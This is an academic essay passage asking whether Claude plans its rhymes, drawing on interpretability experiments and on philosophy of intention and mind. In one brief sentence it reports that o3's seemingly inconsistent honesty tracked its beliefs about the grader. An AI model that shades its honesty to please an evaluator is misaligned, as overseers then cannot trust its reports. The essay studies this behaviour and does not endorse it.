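When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the activation at the line break in Claude Opus 4.6, the same edit produced lines ending in "mouse" and "house" about equally often. The edited activation had not settled which word would end the line, so the words sampled afterwards must have determined it. The activation was artificial, though, and a natural one might do more to settle the ending.

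The claim that the losing word shapes the line also needs better evidence. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", Claude switched to a transition that suited "habit". This shows that "habit" could replace "rabbit", but not that it was already influencing the line. To show that, researchers would have to suppress "habit" alone and see whether the middle of the line changes while the ending stays the same.

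If the middle does change, Bratman's "guiding desire" may describe both representations better than "intention" does. Claude would then be like the woman with two job applications. But Hugh McCann objected in 1991 that Bratman's distinction creates too many intention-like states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative on which a guiding desire is an intention, and the demand for consistency can be overridden when it makes sense to pursue two outcomes in the hope of getting one. On this view, "rabbit" and "habit" could both be intentions, and Williams's objection would be much weaker.

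### Keeping a plan B

Friedman and Duede defend the possibility of commitment while keeping Bratman's distinction. People who know that a plan may fail often carry it out in a way that leaves an attractive alternative open, and that alternative influences how they pursue the first plan. Friedman and Duede draw on Paul's *Plan B* (2022), which argues that striving against the odds can be rational partly because a person has invested in a backup. They see no great difference between a person in this position and a model that has chosen one rhyme word while another continues to affect the line.

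An agent can be committed to one plan while an alternative still influences what it does. For example, a woman driving to the airport might take the road past a railway station in case the traffic is bad. The option of taking the train has affected her route, but she still intends to drive.

*Trust and Contingency Plans* (2023), however, describes a plan B as second-best, something to fall back on if the first choice doesn't work out. The woman should take the train only if something interferes with driving. If she took it on three out of ten mornings when the roads were clear, it would be hard to argue that she had been committed to driving each time.

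Claude passes part of this test. It switched to "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit", as we would expect if "habit" were a backup. The even split between "mouse" and "house" in Opus 4.6 doesn't fit that pattern, because neither word seems to have been the first choice. But sampling can also create an obstacle. An unlikely word early in the line may make the first choice hard to reach, and turning to the second would then be sensible. Researchers could check how well the first choice still fitted when the model turned away from it. If it often fitted well, the other word was not just a backup.

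Friedman and Duede use the possibility that Claude has a plan B, without insisting that it does, to argue that studying representations in isolation is not enough. This argument is part of a broader case for studying behaviour.

### Plans that don't last and features that do nothing else

Suppose a model represents "rabbit" at the line break and begins "His hunger was" because those words can lead there. It then samples "deep" by chance and abandons "rabbit", even though "deep as that of a starving rabbit" would have worked. The model planned, because it chose its first words based on a represented ending and how to reach it. But it gave up the plan at the first obstacle, so on Bratman's account it did not intend to end on "rabbit". If no sensible line could still have reached "rabbit", dropping the word would not be a sign of weak commitment.

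Bratman's reasons for keeping intentions stable apply only partly to such a model. People save time by not reconsidering, but a language model does a similar amount of computation for each token whether it keeps its planned ending or picks a new one. Coordination is a better reason for it to keep the ending, because if it has already written "starving" to prepare for "rabbit", a new ending may not fit that word.

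To count as an intention, a planned word must also keep guiding what the model writes. The activation at the line break stays available to later words, so "rabbit" remains represented there even if the model is no longer working toward it. Researchers should therefore test whether the model still uses the representation, as well as whether a probe can find it.

The opposite case is a stable feature that never constrains any other. For example, a feature might make a model end every letter with "Best wishes". It is active from the first word and persists through every disturbance, but no earlier sentence depends on it. When the user asks for "Yours faithfully", the model writes both sign-offs. A cached policy could produce this behaviour, and we don't need the word "intention" to describe it.

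Whether a state counts as an intention is less obvious if it has never come into conflict with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of planning to blink at three o'clock, which requires no preparation. If an optician asks the person to keep her eyes open at that moment, she has to refuse or give up the blink. Her intention is disposed to exclude conflicting ones even if none ever arises. To find out whether the "Best wishes" feature has the same disposition, researchers would have to create a conflict.

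### Testing for commitment

To test stability, researchers could give Claude the carrot line and then supply the first few words of the second line. Some openings would leave "rabbit" easy to reach, some would make it awkward, and some would rule it out. They would repeat each trial with the "rabbit" and "habit" features suppressed at the line break, to estimate how often Claude would choose "rabbit" without having picked it earlier. If, after awkward openings, Claude ended on "rabbit" in 60% of normal trials and 20% of suppressed ones, the 40-point difference would measure how far the earlier choice persists when circumstances change. The difference should disappear after openings that rule the word out, because stability in Bratman's sense allows an agent to drop an intention it can no longer carry out.

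A constant push towards "rabbit" could produce the same 40 points without the model having settled on a word. To test for this, researchers could strengthen "habit" at the line break in small steps. If the "rabbit" and "habit" features only bias the output, both should remain active and affect the middle of the line. If the model settles on one word, that word's feature should suppress the other, as "down" suppressed "right" in the Sokoban network. The line endings alone would not distinguish these cases, because a small difference in strength can make one word almost certain when the model converts its scores into probabilities.

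Testing for mutual consistency requires two planned words that could conflict. A prompt could ask for a second line with two different rhymes for "grab it", one in the middle and one at the end. Researchers would first check that injecting "rabbit" at the line break controls the last word in ordinary couplets, then make the same injection here. If a plan to end on "rabbit" rules that word out elsewhere, Claude should put "habit" in the middle, as in "By force of habit, like a rabbit". Because the middle word comes first, Claude could not be avoiding a word it had already written. If the injected feature only makes "rabbit" more likely, the word should tend to appear at the first opportunity, as the injected words did in Jacopin's small models.

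## From a planning mechanism to a model that plans

Even if "rabbit" behaved like an intention in all of these trials, it would still be a state of one mechanism inside a network. "Claude plans its rhymes" is a statement about the whole system, and getting there from the mechanism takes an argument:

1. The network contains a planning mechanism.
2. That mechanism controls what the network writes.
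3. If a planning mechanism inside a system controls the system's output, the system plans.
4. So the model plans.

Experiments can support the first two premises. The third is a philosophical claim, and in this form it is false. A bus contains a driver who plans the route and controls where the bus goes, but the bus doesn't plan. By contrast, it seems natural to say that a self-driving car plans its route, because the unit that works out the route is part of how the car works. The premise therefore needs a condition about how the mechanism belongs to the system, and philosophers disagree about what that condition should be.

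### Objections to the first two premises

A system can represent its world in detail, and use the representation, without planning. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on written records of Othello moves. Researchers could use probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When they flipped one square in that internal board, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. But nobody has found that it simulates future moves to look for a way to win, so Millière and Buckner allow that it may have only a sophisticated learned policy. The first premise therefore needs evidence of planning, such as the goal swap and the link change, not just of a world model.

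In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) object to the labels researchers give to internal states. Suppose part of an image classifier responds most strongly to a pattern that looks to us like a dog's snout. If we conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts, we are relying on our own description of what is only an arrangement of pixels. They also imagine a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina that lights up whenever someone thinks about Aristotle. This would not show that the person was representing Argentina.

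The objection has less force against the couplet experiments, because researchers base the label "rabbit" on how the feature looks to them and can also use it to predict what happens when they suppress the feature or put it into another poem. According to Millière and Buckner, most theories of representation require that a state carry information about something and that the system use that information. They add that a real representation can also be wrong, so a theory must say what the state is supposed to represent, usually based on what training selected it to do.

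Given such an account, researchers can test whether an error comes from a misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe shows that the model has represented the subject as plural, and correcting that representation also corrects the verb, the misrepresentation probably caused the error. The same test would work on a couplet that fails to rhyme. If the model's state at the line break encoded a word with the wrong sound, and replacing that word fixed the rhyme, there would be a stronger case for calling the state a representation of the ending.

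The second premise is true of only some outputs. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, and Leela sometimes finds a winning continuation but plays another move. Millière and Buckner similarly report that language models have a general mechanism for judging syllogisms, but that their knowledge of the world can override it when a valid conclusion is unbelievable. Partial control doesn't defeat the argument, since people who can plan also act from habit, but it limits the conclusion to the outputs that the mechanism controlled. For example, Claude may have planned a particular line even if it doesn't generally plan its poems.

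Predicting the next word of a couplet could well involve planning the line, so a model that predicts the next token may also plan. Some sceptics would deny that the model plans whatever the mechanism does, on the grounds that a language model only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The training objective shaped the network but doesn't describe everything the network learned to do, and later training often rewards other things. Cappelen and Dever compare the sceptics' inference to concluding that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is a basketball player.

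### Parts and wholes

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished personal from sub-personal explanations. A personal explanation concerns the whole person, who brakes because she sees a child near the road, while a sub-personal one concerns her parts, such as the visual system that works out how far away the child is. Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction* explains why this was controversial. Psychologists in the 1960s were dividing abilities such as depth perception into smaller ones and assigning each to a subsystem, which they described as evaluating or remembering. Dennett defended these accounts as genuine psychological explanations, although philosophers had traditionally attributed mental states only to whole persons.

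Critics said that this committed the mereological fallacy, the mistake of describing a part in terms that are true only of the whole, such as calling a hydrogen atom wet because water is wet. Max Bennett and Peter Hacker made this objection to neuroscience in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They drew on Wittgenstein's remark that only a living human being, and what behaves like one, can be said to see or be conscious. On their view, it makes no sense to say that a brain decides something, and it would make no more sense to say that a group of features plans a rhyme.

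Dennett replied that describing a part in the same terms as the whole is a mistake only if the part does not behave similarly. Research has to settle whether parts of the brain do something enough like guessing or deciding, and he thought it had shown that they do. Critics also complained that explaining an intelligent person by an intelligent part leaves the part's intelligence unexplained. Dennett answered that the explanation makes progress if each part is simpler than the whole and the simplest parts need no psychological description. The Sokoban network fits this answer well, because its kernels only pass numbers between neighbouring squares, which can be described without saying that a kernel plans.

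Bennett and Hacker object to applying descriptions of the whole to a part, but the argument about Claude goes the other way, from part to whole. Only some descriptions of a part are also true of the whole. If a woman's stomach is digesting lunch, she is digesting lunch, but if her neurons are firing, she is not firing. No general rule settles whether a model plans if a mechanism inside it does.

Their view exposes a risk of circularity, though. If only whole systems can plan, a "planning mechanism" must be a mechanism by which a whole system plans, just as vocal cords help a person to speak but do not speak themselves. Using the phrase in this sense builds the conclusion into the first premise. The first premise therefore has to define the mechanism by what it does, such as its results in the goal swap and the link change, and leave open whether the whole system plans.

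Other philosophers separate the two kinds of explanation more sharply. They hold that a personal explanation shows that an action made sense given the person's reasons, while a sub-personal explanation gives only causes. Hornsby (2000) argues in *Personal and sub-personal* that we can see the mind causing things only at the personal level. If this is right, no experiment on activations could by itself establish that Claude wrote "starving" in order to reach "rabbit".

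Dennett's original distinction leaves open how the two kinds of explanation are related, as Drayson points out. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, also notes that philosophers have applied "personal" and "subpersonal" to states, facts, events and levels, which has caused much confusion. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) proposes applying the terms primarily to descriptive statements. On that proposal, "the state at the line break made 'starving' more likely" and "Claude chose 'starving' to set up 'rabbit'" could describe the same events, but the second is a stronger claim and needs more evidence.

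### How far ahead people prepare their words

Human speech is a useful test of the third premise because speakers clearly plan some of what they say. When a woman tells a friend that her brother is an accountant, something in her has to prepare "accountant", or at least its first sound, before she says "an". She intends to tell her friend what her brother does, but she normally has no intention about which article to use.

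Slips of the tongue show how automatic this preparation is. In *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances* (1971), the linguist Victoria Fromkin described a speaker who meant to say "an eating marathon" and said "a meeting arathon". The "m" moved to the earlier word, and some process in speech production matched the article to it. The speaker cannot have intended "a", because it fits a word they never meant to say.

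People prepare the meanings of words further ahead than their sounds. Antje Meyer (1996) asked Dutch speakers to describe pairs of pictures with phrases such as "the arrow and the bag" while they heard a distracting word. A distractor related in meaning to either noun delayed the start of the phrase, so the speakers had probably begun to select both nouns before they spoke. A distractor that sounded like the first noun let them start sooner, but one that sounded like the second did not, so they had apparently prepared the sound of only the first.

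The timing depends on the task. Zenzi Griffin and Kathryn Bock (2000) tracked people's eyes as they described pictures and found that speakers looked at an object a little under a second before naming it. Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets (2002) had people give the answers to sums in full sentences. Harder sums delayed the start of the sentence, even when the answer came at the end. When speakers had to start before a deadline, they did some of the arithmetic while talking.

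These findings limit what experiments on the choice between "a" and "an" can establish about language models. A person about to say "accountant" uses that word to choose "an" without intending to say "an", so a similar mechanism in the largest Qwen model Hanna and Ameisen studied is no evidence that the model intends to say "an". It is also no evidence that the model lacks intentions, because a person's speech system prepares the article as part of saying something the person does intend, and an experiment that examined only the article would miss that intention.

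Unlike a speaker preparing an article ("a" or "an"), a poet who picks "rabbit" before writing the second line can tell someone which word she has picked, drop it if she learns that another verse already uses it, or choose a title to go with it. Drayson describes a related distinction by the philosopher Stephen Stich, who separated beliefs from states such as our stored knowledge of grammar. We can be conscious of our beliefs and combine them freely in reasoning. Our stored grammar affects every sentence we say, but it is isolated, so we can't report it or draw conclusions from it.

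Stich's distinction suggests a condition for the third premise, namely that a planning mechanism makes the whole system a planner if the rest of the system can use the plan. The condition need not include consciousness. English speakers reliably say "cute old purple house" rather than "purple old cute house" without being aware of any rule, and it still seems right to say that they know how to order adjectives. The bus does not meet the condition because it has no other processes that could use the driver's plan.

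Researchers could test this condition by giving Claude the carrot line and asking which word will end the next line. The answer "rabbit" would prove little, because Claude could work it out when asked. They could then inject the feature for "green" at the line break and ask again. Nothing in the carrot line points to "green", so if Claude named it, the injected state would be available for reports as well as for writing verse. They would also have to check that the feature does not simply make Claude say "green" in answer to any question. Claude might not be able to report the state, since Dong and colleagues found that models were worse than probes at estimating the length of their own responses.

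### Stable dispositions or successful explanations

Integration is only one proposal among the many views Millière and Buckner survey on whether language models have beliefs, desires and similar states. Some philosophers think the question is confused. Others treat descriptions of models in these terms as a useful fiction, so "Claude plans its rhymes" helps us talk about the model but isn't literally true. Those who think the descriptions could be true disagree mainly about how much the internal mechanism matters.

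Representationalists hold that a system has a belief or a desire only if it has an internal state with the right content and the right role in the system as a whole. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations but leave open whether the models have stable dispositions to act. They think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that these models have beliefs and desires. Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see its outputs as different means to one end.

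They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals, such as winning at chess or writing a good poem. Or the varied behaviour might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Højmark and colleagues' results give the second reply some support, with the grader in place of the user, because o3's seemingly inconsistent honesty followed its beliefs about the grader. But a single stable goal of this kind would not show that the model plans, because a cached policy could also reliably please a grader.

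Coding agents offer better evidence of stable direction, because they divide a large task into parts, write and test code, and change their approach when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution: users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memory of the last, and several kinds of training and instruction shape the agents' behaviour without a clear order of priority. The first reason seems weak against planning, because an employee who works out how to do what her manager asked is still planning. The lack of memory also matters less for a plan than for an enduring desire, since a plan only has to last as long as the task.

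On the rival view, interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Dennett, who developed the best-known version, called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that a good explanation should make accurate predictions, make them in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and make them easy to derive.

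Saying that an apple wants to fall meets only the last criterion, because nothing tells us in advance when the apple will have this desire. Saying that a woman wants coffee does better, because it lets us predict that she will go to a café, stop after a few cups, and maybe want coffee again tomorrow. Physics could in principle predict all this more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation. Lederman and Mahowald think a similar case supports attributing beliefs and intentions to language models. They expect that case to hold even as interpretability improves, just as the case for attributing beliefs to humans still holds despite neuroscience.

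An interpretationist, then, would say that Claude plans its rhymes if that description predicts what Claude will write better than a simpler one does. The "rabbit" features are not essential to this judgment. A single couplet is a weak test, because improvisation would often produce the same line. A better test would add constraints that only some endings can satisfy, such as a request that the first letters of the words in the second line spell out its last word. A model that chose its ending late would usually fail this test.

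Block's table of stored conversations is a problem for interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald say that the early chatbot ELIZA has no beliefs, even if it fools someone for an hour, because describing it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes. Block's table, being complete, would make no such mistakes, and a description listing its entries would be far too long to use. The easiest way to predict its replies would be to treat it as a person who plans. An interpretationist must either accept that the table plans or add a condition about what happens inside the system, which would concede much of what representationalists want.

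### Does mechanism matter?

Cappelen and Dever argue that finding a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. They start from ordinary observations, such as ChatGPT answering questions, and infer that it has the beliefs and intentions that answering involves. Their case against sufficiency is the argument about labels, which uses the example of neurons in the shape of Argentina.

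Cappelen and Dever argue against necessity by imagining a speaker whose brain contains a module with the rules of grammar. The speaker rarely uses the module while talking and instead adapts remembered sentences using shortcuts. At quiet moments, the module checks the shortcuts and corrects any that break the rules. They hold that the speaker is following the rules of grammar, although someone who examined the brain during speech would find only shortcuts. They add that the module could even be outside the head, for example in a linguist who occasionally corrects the speaker.

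Applying this argument to planning would make the category too broad. Leela's policy network learned from a tree search much as the shortcuts learn from the module. By the same reasoning, Leela would be searching whenever it chose a move, even if it relied entirely on stored patterns. "Planning" would then include any habit formed by planning, and the word would no longer distinguish planning from habit. Even if following a rule depends on how someone acquired her habits, planning depends on the process she is using at the time.

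Friedman and Duede are more moderate. They argue that studies of mechanism are useful but have to start from behaviour in many contexts. Their example is research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field. Scientists had studied the fish's responses using signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much more local signals, and testing with such signals revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

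Friedman and Duede also point out that different mental states can look alike in a narrow test. A lawyer may treat her client as innocent throughout a trial without believing it. If a probe showed that "innocent" was guiding her speech, we still wouldn't know whether she believed it or only accepted it for the trial. Only her behaviour outside the trial would show the difference. For language models, they suggest varying the training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the available tools and the amount of earlier conversation.

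This criticism applies to the evidence about "rabbit" because most of it comes from one kind of prompt. It would be more reasonable to say that the model plans if the same mechanism also prepared the punchline of a joke or the last step of a proof, rather than working only in couplets. Researchers still need interventions to establish that the mechanism is planning, along with varied behaviour to establish how general the planning is.

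Butlin's account of agency is less demanding than any of these views. It requires only that a system learn which outputs are useful for reaching a goal over several steps. Millière and Buckner think many agents built on language models arguably meet this standard. They report that Butlin's later work sets a stricter standard for desires, which must play a role in practical reasoning and belong to a coherent set of goals that the system has learned. Most current agents don't meet this stricter standard because designers specify their goals.

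A network that learns a cached policy by reinforcement learning can be an agent in this minimal sense without planning.

### Which whole would be the planner

So far "the model" has stood for several things, and a statement about planning can be true of one and false of another. The narrowest is the trained network, a set of fixed weights. The same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, and the plan in one may be to end the next line with "rabbit" while the plan in another is to end it with "night". The network therefore has the ability to plan but no particular plan, much as a sleeping person keeps the ability to speak French without using it.

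A particular plan belongs to one run of the network on one text. The activation that represents "rabbit", for example, exists only while the network processes that text. This fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each session may be a separate agent. It also means that the software that picks each token is part of the whole system. When Claude Opus 4.6 could end a line on either "mouse" or "house", the network and the software together determined the ending.

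The character that a chatbot presents is a third candidate. Suppose a user asks Claude to play a poet who makes up every rhyme at the last moment. If "rabbit" still guided the line from its beginning, the system would be planning while the character improvised. Conversely, a thief in a story may spend a month planning a robbery while the network prepares only a few words at a time. A character's plans are part of what the text describes, so a planning mechanism in the network is not evidence about whether the character plans.

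A character is harder to separate from the system that produces it when the character is the chatbot's ordinary persona, because users address their requests to the persona and the system acts on them. The name "Claude" then refers to both. When researchers say that Claude plans its rhymes, their experiments support this only if "Claude" means the system.

The widest candidate is an agent that combines a language model with tools and stored notes. The abstract of *language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes systems that call a language model repeatedly, keep their goals in readable text, and make and update plans to reach them. Such an agent could plan even if its network did no latent planning. Each call might only read the notes and write one sensible next step. The plan would be in the notes, and the agent would follow it because every later call reads them.

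The goal swap and the link change also apply to these agents, and are easier to carry out. A researcher could change the goal in a coding agent's notes, or tell the agent that a program it relies on no longer works, and see whether the remaining steps change accordingly. If the agent carried on as before, the written plan would not be guiding its actions. Evidence about the agent is therefore largely independent of evidence about the network, and a latent plan for a rhyme is no reason to expect the agent to plan a month's work.

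In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle question whether agency is purely a property of an individual system. A user who asks a model for a couplet supplies the goal, and developers decide which tools an agent has. This affects who deserves credit or blame for what an agent does, but the model can still do the planning, just as an architect plans a house that a client commissioned.

### From an active feature to an intention

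The table lists the statements from weakest to strongest, and each requires all the evidence needed for the rows above it, plus more. "The model" means the network together with the software that picks its tokens, running on one text, except in the row about rhymes in general. This order suits claims that rest on internal mechanisms, but an interpretationist could accept the last four statements on behavioural evidence alone.

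| Statement | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| A feature for "rabbit" is active early. | The feature responds to "rabbit" in other texts, and it is active at the line break before the model writes the word. |
| The feature helps to cause the ending. | Suppressing it makes "rabbit" less likely at the end of the line, and suppressing unrelated features of similar strength does not. |
| The feature shapes the words before the ending. | Replacing it changes the middle of the line, and the new words lead to the new ending even after the steering stops. |
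| The network contains a planning mechanism. | The earlier words change correctly when researchers swap the represented ending, and again when they change which words can lead to it. |
| The model planned this line. | Disabling the mechanism changes this particular line, and other processes in the model, such as those that answer questions about the poem, can use the plan. |
| The model plans its rhymes. | The same holds in most of a varied sample of poems, under different instructions and without artificially strong features. |
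| The model has the goal of ending on "rabbit". | When something blocks the usual wording, the model finds other ways to reach the word, and it does so because of the represented ending. |
| The model intends to end on "rabbit". | The model settles on the word over its rivals, keeps to it through minor disturbances, gives it up when no sensible line can reach it, and avoids other choices that conflict with it. |
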